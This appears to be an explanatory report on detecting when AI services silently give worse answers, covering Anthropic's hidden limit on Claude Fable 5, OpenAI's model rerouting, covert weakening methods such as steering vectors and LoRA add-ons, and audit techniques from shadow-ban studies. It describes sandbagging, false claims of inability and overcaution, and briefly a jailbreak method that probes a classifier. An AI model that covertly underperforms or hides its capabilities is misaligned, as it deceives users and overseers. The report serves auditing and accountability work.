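# Detecting silent degradation of answers by AI systems from outside the provider

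## What silent degradation is and why it is hard to see

Silent degradation is the practice of giving users of an AI service a worse answer than the service could give, under some condition, without telling them. It can happen in chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in the programming interfaces (APIs) that other companies use to build the same models into their products. The closest earlier practice is the shadow ban on social media, where a platform makes an account less visible to others without telling its owner. People outside the provider have good reason to want to detect silent degradation, since they rely on these answers for their work and sometimes for their health. But they have only what researchers call black-box access, meaning they can send requests and read answers but can't see the model or the systems around it.

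Suppose an engineer pastes a program into an assistant and asks why it runs slowly. The program has two faults: it reopens the same file thousands of times, which wastes a few seconds, and it compares every customer record with every other, which wastes an hour. A full answer names and fixes both. In an open refusal, the assistant says it will not help with this program. In a visible fallback, the engineer sees a notice that a weaker model is handling the request, and that model finds only the file problem. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, now handles some requests to Claude Fable 5 this way. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz quotes the company's statement that flagged requests go to the older Opus 4.8 and that users see this every time. In silent degradation, the assistant describes only the file problem, without any notice, in the tone of a complete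 diagnosis.

That silently degraded answer can match the fallback answer word for word, except that it lacks the notice. An engineer who saw the notice would know to check again, and after a refusal would ask elsewhere. Without either, the engineer fixes the file handling, saves a few seconds, and may well conclude that the program cannot run any faster.

### Three conditions

An answer counts as silently degraded when all of these hold:

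1. A better answer was available. The same service, as it stood that day, would have answered the same request better in other circumstances.
2. A trigger made the difference. A trigger is a feature of the request, the user or the moment: a topic, say, or an account's country, or an hour of heavy demand.
3. Nobody told the user.

An answer is degraded only if it is worse than what the service actually offers, so ordinary errors do not count. If a model gets a drug dose wrong for everyone who asks, the answer is bad but not degraded. The comparison also excludes any stronger model that the company has not released.

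The trigger separates degradation from random variation. A language model produces text by repeatedly drawing the next word, or piece of a word, from weighted candidates, so the same request sent twice usually returns two different texts, and one may be better. Degradation therefore means that, over many repetitions, answers are worse on average with the trigger than without it, which a single disappointing reply cannot establish.

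The last condition excludes refusals, visible fallbacks and openly partial answers, such as a summary that begins by stating that it covers only the first two chapters. The sensible standard for disclosure is to tell the user when the answer is given. By that standard, Anthropic's original limit on Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, was silent even though the company had announced it in a passage of a 319-page document. The passage stated that the safeguards would not be visible to the user. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted it at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* and credited another writer, Jonathon Ready, with drawing attention to it.

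A false claim of inability looks like a refusal, but it belongs with silent degradation because it hides what the system can do. *Won't vs. Can't* describes an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which could draw pictures with keyboard characters but often said it lacked the ability when users asked for subjects it treated as harmful. Those users could see that they had no picture, but they didn't learn that the model could have drawn one.

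Researchers usually call deliberate underperformance by a model "sandbagging". Silent degradation is a broader term that also covers cases where the model works normally but another part of the service weakens the result. The term applies regardless of intent, since a rule that a company wrote to save computing costs can degrade answers as much as one it wrote to hold back a competitor.

### Weakened, hedged or cut short

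Weakened content has the length and structure of a good answer, but its substance is worse. For example, a user might ask which statistical test suits a small, lopsided sample and get the textbook default, which works best on large or symmetrical samples. The explanation is fluent and the formula is correct. Users who know little about statistics are more likely both to ask this question and to miss the problem with the reply.

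Hedging leaves the right content in place but surrounds it with doubt. For example, a system that would normally answer "yes, avoid it" when asked whether two common medicines are dangerous together instead replies that interactions vary and that some patients may wish to seek advice. This kind of degradation is hard to identify because hedging is often appropriate. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, and no answer above a hedged wrong one (OpenAI, 2025). It counts needless doubt as a flaw even when the answer is correct, so a model that knows a standard piece of data by heart should not preface it with "If I remember correctly". To classify a hedge as degradation, an auditor has to show that the same system states the same fact without hedging to someone else.

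Truncation and omission shorten the answer or leave parts of it out, as in the engineer's half-diagnosis. *Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* reports a test of this using HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical-advice prompts. The researchers reworded the questions to imply that the person asking was evil, and compared the replies with those to control rewordings. They excluded every case in which the model refused or dwelt on ethics more than on medicine. The remaining replies still scored lower because they contained less detail, though the advice they did give was no worse. Omission is the hardest of these forms to catch from one answer, because a reader who checked each statement in such a reply would find nothing to correct.

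### The layers between a user and an answer

A typical large service has at least seven layers between a request and its answer, and any of them can make the answer worse. Their order varies by service.

The service may first attach account data to the request, such as the subscription plan, location, and notes from earlier conversations. OpenAI's Model Spec allows rules to vary with characteristics of the user, such as age. The provider, or the company whose app the person is using, then places hidden instructions ahead of the user's own words. OpenAI acknowledged that developers who build on its models may not know that OpenAI's system messages exist or what they contain, and that users may not know about either OpenAI's messages or the developer's.

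Classifiers, usually smaller models, then label the request by topic or risk, which can trigger special handling. These labels are sometimes wrong. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had deliberately tuned its safeguards to be cautious and that benign requests would sometimes trigger them. A router picks the model that will answer, and its choice can depend on something as simple as a message count. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limits on a larger model, but did not list it in the model menu, according to company notices collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

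The next component is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Training can make a model answer some people or topics less fully, without any separate component intervening. Most leading models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a provider can cap its length. A lower cap tends to worsen answers to hard problems, but more reasoning does not always help. In a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic noted that the model did best on one benchmark, Vending-Bench, at "high" effort rather than "max". OpenAI hides this reasoning from users, except for an occasional summary, so they cannot easily tell whether it was cut short. Finally, output filters check the finished text and can block, cut or replace parts of it before the user sees it.

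Answers can also degrade for innocent reasons. When a ChatGPT conversation gets very long, the system drops older material to make room, and OpenAI has noted that the user may not be aware of this. The next answer then ignores something the user explained earlier, and to the user this looks the same as a deliberate cut.

An outsider sees only the request and the answer. The service normally displays a model name too, but the provider chooses that name, and it doesn't show which instructions, classifiers or limits are in force. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the societal effects of advanced AI, points out that a company can quickly switch a conditional change on or off, and can aim it at a demographic group, a political party or one person. The paper adds that such a change would be far easier to hide than a change in what the company trains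 the model to do.

Silent degradation is even harder to detect when it is rare. In the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic estimated that its hidden limit on Fable 5 would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Someone who sent 1,000 requests typical of that traffic would have had roughly a three in four chance of never encountering the limit. An auditor who doesn't know where to look will usually find nothing, which is only weak evidence that there is no degradation.

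### Four questions for an audit

An audit of an AI service may try to establish four things, each harder than the last:

1. Do the answers differ?
2. What triggers the difference?
3. Which layer causes it?
4. Did anyone intend it?

Suppose an auditor in November 2026 compares a free ChatGPT account with a paid Plus account, both using GPT-6, and finds that the free account gets shorter answers. With enough repetitions, the auditor can be confident that the lengths differ. The auditor must still judge whether the shorter answers are worse, since they may omit only padding.

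To identify the trigger, the auditor has to rule out every other difference between the accounts, such as country, age and past conversations. An outsider can do this by carefully changing one feature at a time. But an outsider who sees only the text may not be able to tell which layer changed, because new weights, a hidden instruction to be brief and an output limit can all produce the same shortened answers.

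An AI system's answers reveal little, if anything, about the provider's intent. In this case, OpenAI explained the change. Its notice of 29 October 2026, which Releasebot reproduces, announced more concise and less flattering GPT-6 replies for free users, users of the cheaper Go plan and people who had not signed in. The change did not apply to the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. Without the notice, the auditor could have measured the difference in length but would have had to guess the reason for it.

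Confirming that a company intended a restriction does not show that it intended every effect. A company may decide to restrict help with cyberattacks, and its classifier may then flag a student's homework on network security, which the company did not mean to restrict. An audit that reports only "the restriction was deliberate" would mislead the student about what happened.

### What developers say they want

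Published rules for model behaviour provide a standard for judging intent. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says that if Claude helps with a task, wholly or in part, it should either do so to the best of its ability or make clear where it falls short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (as quoted by Forethought). Claude need not always give its reasons for declining part of a task, but it should still tell the user that something is missing.

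OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) show that an August revision had already added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the October changes and judged the new text philosophically and practically similar to the old one.

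The October 2025 edition contained a narrow exception. OpenAI ranked a good answer first, then a refusal, then a lie of omission, then an outright lie, and disclosing confidential information last. The lies apply where a refusal would itself reveal something. In one worked example, a user describes a procedure and tries to get confirmation that certain chemicals combine into a weapon. OpenAI marked a refusal there as a violation, and marked as compliant a reply that the model was not aware of any such application. That reply meets the three conditions above for silent degradation. OpenAI expected such prompts to be extremely unlikely in normal use, and it ruled out lying to protect instructions that nobody had explicitly marked as confidential.

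Models do not always follow these texts. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that overall compliance with the Model Spec was 72 percent for GPT-4o and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. A model can therefore break a published norm without anyone at the company intending it, so a breach alone is poor evidence that the company chose that behavior.

The norms also leave much of the service uncovered. Forethought argues that Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5 plausibly ran against the constitution's wording, because the constitution set a target for training the model and the limit acted on the model from outside. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That commitment covers one outside layer, hidden instructions, but does not mention classifiers, routers or limits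 on reasoning.

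## How a provider can weaken answers without saying so

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a launch post and a system card, a long document reporting the company's safety tests. The launch post listed the subjects on which Fable 5 would hand requests to the weaker Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor). Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened. The hidden limit applied to requests aimed at developing frontier (the most capable) language models. It appeared only in the system card, on page 13 according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

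Anthropic's examples of such requests were building pretraining pipelines (the systems that prepare and feed in training data), spreading training over many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic wrote in the card that it feared speeding up AI development in general, and in particular helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without matching safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but a contract mainly restrains companies that intend to keep it. Anthropic wanted a barrier that also worked against those most willing to break the terms.

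Anthropic expected the affected 0.03 percent of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, and nobody else was affected, the limit would have applied to at least three in ten of their requests. Large AI developers probably send far more than the average, which would lower that share. Still, a limit that rarely affects general traffic can often affect the people it targets. In the passage, which Mowshowitz preserves, Anthropic added that it expected little effect on anything except frontier development, and that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests".

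### Two days in June

Critics responded within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their posts in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strongly supported the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Anthropic had already lost goodwill among programmers, who had complained earlier in the year that unannounced changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, had made it worse.

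Some of these people objected to any restriction on AI research, while others objected mainly to hiding it. Lambert objected to both but treated them as separate issues. On launch day, in the Interconnects newsletter piece *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert asked why Anthropic had no classifier that openly downgraded AI research requests, as it did for biology.

Many worried about what would count as frontier development. Anthropic had given examples but no clear line, and ordinary companies now do work that only AI laboratories did a few years ago. In the post that Willison had linked to, Jonathon Ready described a small travel company whose software included a search-ranking model he had trained. Kotlikov argued in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that the code that coordinates several chips looks much the same whether someone is training a frontier system or a small model for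 one product, and that a classifier cannot tell from the code how big the project is.

On Wednesday, 10 June, Anthropic reversed the policy. Under the new one, a visible fallback would replace the hidden limit, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake). It called this the wrong trade-off and apologised, but kept the restriction itself. A spokesperson further justified the restriction to Fortune by saying that the United States and its allies lead in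 advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

Anthropic then rewrote the system card. The current version describes the visible fallback in Section 1.5 as if the model had launched that way, though a changelog entry of 11 June records that an earlier version described different safeguards. The original wording survives because bloggers had copied it. Anthropic also kept a short account of the first version in a later chapter, describing it as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

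### Changing what the model reads or computes

Anthropic wrote in the original card that the limit would act "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". It did not specify which of these it was using. With any of them, a classifier would first have to flag the request, and the service would then change how the model handled it.

Suppose a small company is training a model on 64 chips and asks an AI system why the job runs barely faster than it did on 32. An expert would see from the timing log the company pasted into the chat that the chips spend most of their time waiting to exchange results.

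**Prompt modification** changes the text that the model reads. The service can add an instruction before the user's message, for example to keep the advice general and not discuss communication between chips. It can also reword the question or remove half of the timing log. The model then answers the altered text as it normally would, and recommends larger batches of data and faster disks, which is competent advice but doesn't address the user's problem.

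A hidden instruction leaves the model's abilities intact, so answers should weaken only where the instruction applies. For example, the model avoids one subject however the user rephrases the question, but handles closely related subjects well. The model may also reveal the instruction by mentioning a constraint the user never set, or by reciting the instruction when asked. Models sometimes invent such instructions, though, so this is weak evidence. API customers, who are billed by the token (a word or piece of a word), can also check whether the count of input tokens is higher than what they sent, since an inserted instruction could raise it. However, the provider does the counting and can leave out its own additions.

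**A steering vector** works inside the model. As a model reads and writes, each of its layers represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Engineers can run the model on two sets of text, say expert and mediocre answers to the same engineering questions, and record the activations at one layer. They average each set and subtract the expert average from the mediocre one. The result is a list of numbers, *v*, that points roughly from good engineering towards bad. While the model answers a flagged request, the service adds some of *v* at every token:

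h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the model's unaltered activation, *h′* is the altered one, and α sets the strength of the change. When α is zero, the model is unchanged, and engineers can raise α until the answers are as weak as they want.

The user's words reach the model unchanged, and there is no hidden text for it to repeat. The provider risks setting α too high, which pushes the activations outside the range in which the model works properly and makes the writing repetitive or confused. A smaller α can worsen the model's judgement while leaving the prose smooth. The company with 64 chips might get an answer that ranks communication between chips fourth among the likely causes and proposes a fix that does not quite work. Since the vector acts on the whole reply, it may also damage parts unrelated to the subject. If the company had asked in the same message for the model to reformat a list of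 dates, mistakes in the dates would be a clue.

Anthropic ran into this general kind of trouble with early prototypes of the hidden limit, which caused repeated reasoning failures, according to the card's chapter on model welfare. Anthropic compared the failures to "answer thrashing", its term for a model that keeps going back and forth between answers, but did not attribute them to a particular method. Because the prototypes seemed to distress the model, Anthropic began tracking signs of distress in the text and in the model's internal activity. It found no more of them in the version it launched than in the unrestricted model. This does not establish that every other trace had gone, but Anthropic had looked for disturbances and worked on them before release, so an outsider should not count on finding crude ones.

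**Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** gives the model a small amount of extra training. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, which is expensive and leaves the provider with a second full-sized model to run. The cheaper approach freezes the weights and trains a small add-on. In the most common version, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, a large grid of weights *W* becomes

W′ = W + BA

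where *B* is a tall, thin grid and *A* a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With *B* only eight columns wide and *A* eight rows high, the two hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4 percent as many. Multiplied together they still produce a correction for every number in *W*.

To weaken a model on one subject, a provider could train an add-on with questions about frontier development paired with mediocre answers. It would mix in ordinary questions with the model's usual answers to preserve the model's other skills. The provider would keep the add-on beside the main model and apply it only to flagged requests.

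While the add-on is active, the model is actually worse at the subject, and there is no instruction that could leak. Its errors should be consistent, so if the company asked about its chips ten times, nearly every reply might bring up batch sizes. The effects of fine-tuning also tend to spread beyond the training examples, so clues may appear in neighbouring subjects, such as ordinary scientific computing, or in small habits of phrasing picked up from the mediocre answers. These clues are faint, and of the methods Anthropic named, this is probably the hardest to recognise from text alone.

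### Changing the service around the model

A provider can also weaken the service around a model without changing the model itself. The simplest way is to have a router send the customer's request to an older or smaller model, which differs in knowledge, speed and style, while the interface still shows the name of the model the customer chose.

How easily users notice a switch to another model depends a great deal on the task. Two users described Fable 5's visible fallback to Opus 4.8 in comments on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One was checking doubtful mathematics in a machine-learning paper and said Opus 4.8's work was good enough that they noticed the switch only because of the notice. The other had asked for help with a "bug taxonomy ratchet", a term that Opus 4.8 did not recognize but Fable 5 recognized immediately in a new chat.

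Anthropic's benchmark results have the same pattern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version that Anthropic supplies to vetted partners, have identical weights but different safeguards, so comparing them shows roughly how much the fallback lowers scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks done by typing commands to a computer, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent. Fable 5 triggered a safeguard in 20.9 percent of its attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished those attempts. The scores still differed by less than four points, some of which may be chance. Switching could lower the score only slightly because Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 percent on its own. The two models were further apart on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a test built from real software projects, where Fable 5 scored 29.3 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 percent. An auditor who suspects a switch would learn more from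 tasks like those, because both models succeed on easier ones.

A provider can keep the same model but reduce its reasoning effort, either by giving it a lower effort setting or by stopping its reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and making it answer. In the 64-chip case, the model might find a slow disk in the first lines of the log and reply before reaching the lines that show the chips waiting. Such errors should occur mostly in problems that take several steps, while answers to simple factual questions stay correct. Replies may also arrive sooner, and an API customer may be billed for fewer reasoning tokens. Neither sign is conclusive, because speed varies with demand and a more efficient model also uses fewer reasoning tokens.

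Output filters can delete a passage, cut the text short or rewrite the whole answer. Deletion leaves the clearest signs, such as a reference to "step 4" when the list skips from 3 to 5, or a promised code sample that never appears. If the filter removed a paragraph explaining why the chips were waiting, a later sentence might still mention "the communication problem above". A rewrite can remove all these signs. A fixed length limit usually cuts an answer off mid-sentence, but a model given the limit in advance will leave things out and end the answer neatly.

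### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI has switched models mid-conversation, and it disclosed more about this than Anthropic did at first, but less than users wanted. On 2 September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many liked for its warmth, noticed that some replies had a different tone, often after they had written something emotional. Many had not seen the announcement or had not expected it to apply to conversations like theirs. After many complaints, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a safety router that worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

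There was clearly a trigger, so whether this was silent degradation depends on two other conditions set out earlier, whether the answers were worse and whether the change was disclosed. OpenAI held that the answers were better because the substitute handled such messages with more care, but many of the people who received them thought they were worse. Users could find out by asking, but only those who already suspected something would ask.

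A similar dispute arose in February 2026 over Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but this time the substitute was clearly the less capable model. OpenAI had stated in its documentation that it might reroute requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 if its systems flagged them for cyber risk. Programmers doing ordinary work complained that the agent had become slower or less able, and some found the older model's name in their technical logs. OpenAI acknowledged that it had flagged too many requests and said that it was working on notices inside the product. This case differs for an auditor because the logs recorded which model had answered, so users did not have to infer the switch from the quality of the work.

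OpenAI took another approach to risky subjects when it trained GPT-5, released in August 2025. Earlier models were trained to either comply or refuse depending on the request, which works badly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. The newer method, which OpenAI calls safe completions, bases the reward on the answer. Unsafe answers earn little reward however useful they are, and safe answers earn more if they are more helpful. The model therefore learns to help as much as it safely can, perhaps by giving the general principles without the exact figures. When it has to refuse, it learns to explain why and offer safe alternatives.

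If a model answers a question about fireworks by explaining the principles but leaving out the quantities, the omission is silent unless the model mentions it. OpenAI's aims for the training do not guarantee that the model will always do so.

### The argument over hiding a limit

One argument for hiding safeguards is that visible ones are easier to evade. Someone whose request triggers a notice can change a few words, resend it and see whether the notice returns, and a program can do this thousands of times. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points to boundary-point jailbreaking, a method of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute. The method produced universal jailbreaks, which are wordings that defeat a safeguard across many different requests, by repeatedly altering prompts according to whether Anthropic's classifier had flagged them. A hidden limit removes that signal,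 because every attempt produces an answer and the evader has to work out whether it is slightly worse than it should have been.

Mowshowitz thought the hidden limit was a serious mistake, but he considers this reasoning sound. He adds that a provider that reveals its flags has to draw the boundary wider, to leave a margin for people who are testing it, and so catches more innocent requests from other users. This is consistent with what happened after the reversal. Anthropic's spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives, and a reader of Lambert's newsletter reported that a question about an obscure 2012 paper on reinforcement learning had set off a flag.

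It is less clear how much protection the secrecy provided. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks in a footnote why, if hidden limits are harder to evade, Anthropic did not use them against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where misuse would seem to matter more. The company's public explanation stressed narrow targeting and a quick release, which does not really answer the question. Commenters on the post disagreed about whether a hidden limit would fool a serious adversary. One predicted that Chinese developers would study the pattern for a few hours and then treat weakened answers as refusals. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the unrestricted model's work on AI research has nothing to compare the weakened answers with.

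That reply is more persuasive for general advice than for code. A rival laboratory can have Claude write training software and time how fast it runs. It can then disguise the same task as weather simulation, which the classifier might let through, and time that code too. An honest auditor would make the same comparison, usually with a smaller budget, so a limit hidden well enough to defeat a rival laboratory would probably defeat most outside audits.

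The costs of secrecy fall first on people whom the classifier flags by mistake. Kotlikov argues that a user can recover from a mistaken refusal, because the block is visible and there are ways round it, whereas nobody can detect a mistaken silent degradation. The user with the bug taxonomy had recovered in just this way. A notice appeared, the user opened a new chat and explained what had happened, and Fable 5 did the work. Without the notice, that user might have gone on with Opus 4.8 and concluded that the idea was too obscure for the model. (An evader could have told the same story in the new chat, of course, which is the weakness that Anthropic was worried about.)

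Hidden mistakes are also likely to stay uncorrected, because people cannot complain about a flag they never see. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* recalls that Anthropic's earlier classifiers became more precise partly because users complained about them. The post also warns that a hidden limit could widen over the years while outsiders noticed, at most, a general decline with many possible causes.

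A hidden limit may do the most damage to people whose requests it never touches. Ready complained that after a bad answer about an AI component, a developer could no longer tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or a hidden policy had affected the answer. AI safety researchers had the same difficulty, and some became reluctant to use Fable 5 at all because they could not tell whether their work counted as frontier development. Mowshowitz argued that if a limit affects 0.03 percent of requests but leaves someone worrying about it in 3 percent, users are worse off than if the provider openly switched models in 0.3 percent of cases. The 3 and 0.3 percent figures are illustrative, but many people on social media did insist that the true rate must be far above Anthropic's estimate of 0.03 percent, which they had no means of checking.

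After the reversal, Lambert accepted that Anthropic would probably restrict AI research in some form. Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that the silent manipulation had damaged trust more than restricting access would have, and proposed that Anthropic give academics and nonprofit researchers a version without the safeguards. Lambert considered the visible fallback a poor outcome but a workable one, because it was now easy to try Fable 5 on a piece of work and see whether the restriction applied.

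Mowshowitz partly defends the whole industry by arguing that every AI company holds its models back on some subjects in ways that users cannot see, mostly through training, and that companies do not always know what their training has suppressed. On that view, the argument is about degree. Forethought is more concerned that once a company has the skill and machinery to alter answers conditionally, a government could press it to use them for other ends, as governments have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech. A model trained to be honest could then become less honest on one sensitive question, with no change to its published principles.

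Users remained suspicious after the policy ended. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in November 2026 users again accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning work. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company did not degrade such answers when serving them but had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training.

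## What audits of shadow banning did, and where they failed

The users who accused Claude of sabotage in November 2026 could describe what they had seen, but Anthropic gave a different account, and a handful of cases could not settle who was right. Users who complained of shadow bans on Twitter (now X) in 2018 were in much the same position. Researchers eventually tested such complaints on millions of Twitter accounts, using methods that grew out of earlier work on housing, web search and online advertising.

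### From flight lists to sock puppets

Companies were biasing computer results long before social media. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) begins with SABRE, a reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960. Travel agents tended to book the first flight listed, so American's staff chose sorting rules that favoured the airline's own flights, a practice they called "screen science". Agents and rival airlines noticed that the top flight was often much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. American's president told Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 regulators ordered the operators of reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

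The travel agents could compare the top flight with the others on offer, but someone who suspects hidden discrimination usually has to create a comparison. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to do this for racial discrimination in housing. In a later version for the job market, researchers write two equally good CVs, name one applicant Emily and the other Lakisha, and send the CVs to employers at random. If Emily gets more replies over many applications, the name is the likely reason, because nothing else differs systematically.

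Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing online platforms and compared five designs. The most direct is reading the platform's code, but they doubted this would reveal much. Reddit had published most of its ranking code, but expert programmers still disagreed publicly about what part of it did. An auditor can instead survey users, who may misremember, or scrape the platform with automated queries, which works for public pages but doesn't vary who is asking.

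Sock puppet audits do vary who is asking. A program logs in through invented accounts, and the auditor chooses every characteristic of each one, including some that real people may not want to discuss, such as HIV status. Sandvig and colleagues thought that using invented accounts could well break American computer-crime law, so they preferred a fifth design, in which the auditor pays or recruits real people to run the searches. They admitted it seemed absurd that the law would let researchers hire people to run scripted searches but not write a program that posed as a person to run them. Other researchers used sock puppets anyway, and their studies produced two techniques that any test of an AI service can use.

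### Separating a real difference from noise

Two people who type the same words into Google at the same moment may see different links for reasons unrelated to who they are. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2013 conference paper, describes the main causes. Search engines constantly update their indexes, keep slightly different copies in different data centres, and run experiments on some of their users. An earlier search can also affect the next one. A browser in Boston that searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters got links about the chain's shops in Hawaii. On Google this effect disappeared after ten minutes, so the researchers waited eleven minutes between searches.

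They also sent each search from all accounts at once, to the same data centre, from neighbouring internet addresses. Then they added a duplicate account as a control. To test whether Google treated men and women differently, for example, they created a male account, an account marked "other" and two identical female accounts. Any difference between the two female accounts had to be noise, so a difference between the male and female accounts counted only if it was larger. Without such a control pair, an auditor cannot say whether a difference is large or small.

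To measure personalisation for real users, Hannák and colleagues paid 200 Google users to run 80 searches each through the researchers' server, which also ran each search from two new accounts. After subtracting the differences between the new accounts' results, the researchers attributed changes in 11.7 percent of Google results to personalisation. For 100 Bing users, the figure was 15.8 percent.

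The researchers then used sock puppet accounts to find what changed the results. They varied the browser, the age and gender in the profile, and the history of searches, clicks and visits, and ran 120 searches from each account every day for a month. Only location and being logged in made a measurable difference. In one test, an account searched for news 24 times a day and always clicked on Fox News when it appeared among the top results. A month later, Google ranked Fox News about as high for that account as for one that had never clicked on anything.

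A control pair doesn't protect against every mistake. The researchers rented 22 machines in an Amazon data centre in Virginia, but nine of them received British search results, apparently because Google had the wrong location for them. An auditor who had put all the female accounts on those nine machines would have found a large, consistent difference unrelated to gender.

Random assignment guards against this kind of accident, because any odd machine is equally likely to end up in either group. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) introduced AdFisher, a tool that uses random assignment. AdFisher started new browsers in blocks of ten, randomly chose half of each block for one treatment, and had all ten collect ads from a news site. Because the supply of ads changes over time, it compared browsers only within the same block. It then used a permutation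 test, which reshuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the one observed.

The tool's users also did not have to specify in advance what kind of difference to look for. The tool trained a classifier to predict a browser's group from its ads, then tested the classifier on browsers left out of the training. If the predictions were right much more than half the time, the groups were getting different ads. Testing on separate browsers matters because a search through many ads will find some patterns by chance.

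In May 2014, Datta and colleagues set the gender to male or female on Google's Ad Settings page and had 1,000 browsers visit popular job sites. A classifier identified a browser's gender setting from the ads it was shown with 93 percent accuracy. It relied mostly on two ads from a coaching service for jobs paying over $200,000, which were shown 1,852 times to the male browsers and 318 times to the female browsers. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July, accuracy fell to 55 percent, which could easily be chance. The two ads appeared only 48 times in total, all to male browsers. The researchers could not tell whether Google or an advertiser had caused the original difference.

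Another of their experiments tested Google's own disclosure. Five hundred browsers visited websites about substance abuse and afterwards received ads for one rehabilitation centre 3,309 times, while the control group never received them. Google's settings page, which was meant to show users what it had inferred about them, listed no interests for any of the 500. The researchers suggested that the ads appeared because the browsers had visited the centre's own website, since advertisers often show ads to people who have been to their sites. Even so, the page gave users no sign that their visits had changed the ads they saw.

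Standard statistical tests can mislead in experiments like these. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) included comparisons between groups of browsers treated identically, so any significant difference was a false positive. The commonly used chi-squared test produced 12 false positives, while the permutation tests produced one for each measure tried. Browsers in an ad experiment draw on the same pool of ads and the same advertisers' budgets, so counting each ad as independent evidence makes the result look far more certain than it is.

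### Looking for a post from another account

The basic test for a shadow ban uses two accounts and takes a few minutes. The tester posts from one account, then uses a second account that does not follow the first to check whether the post appears in search results and in the replies under a conversation, and whether Twitter suggests the first account's name as the tester types it. Shadowban.eu automated these checks for any username entered, and its developers published their code.

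In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) built that code into a crawler that tested more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles in April 2020. They looked for three kinds of ban and counted a profile as banned if it had any of them.

| Kind of ban | What another user finds | Profiles with this ban |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion ban | The account never appears as a suggestion while someone types its name | 41,071 |
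| Search ban | The account does not appear in search results, even for its exact name | 23,219 |
| Ghost ban | A notice that the tweet is unavailable replaces the account's posts in a conversation | 3,681 |

Le Merrer and colleagues argued that these checks produce no false alarms, because anyone can repeat the search and see that the account is missing. Their counts could only be too low, since Twitter might have reduced visibility in other ways that outsiders didn't know how to test. This is a fair claim about whether an account was visible when checked, but it doesn't cover why the account was missing.

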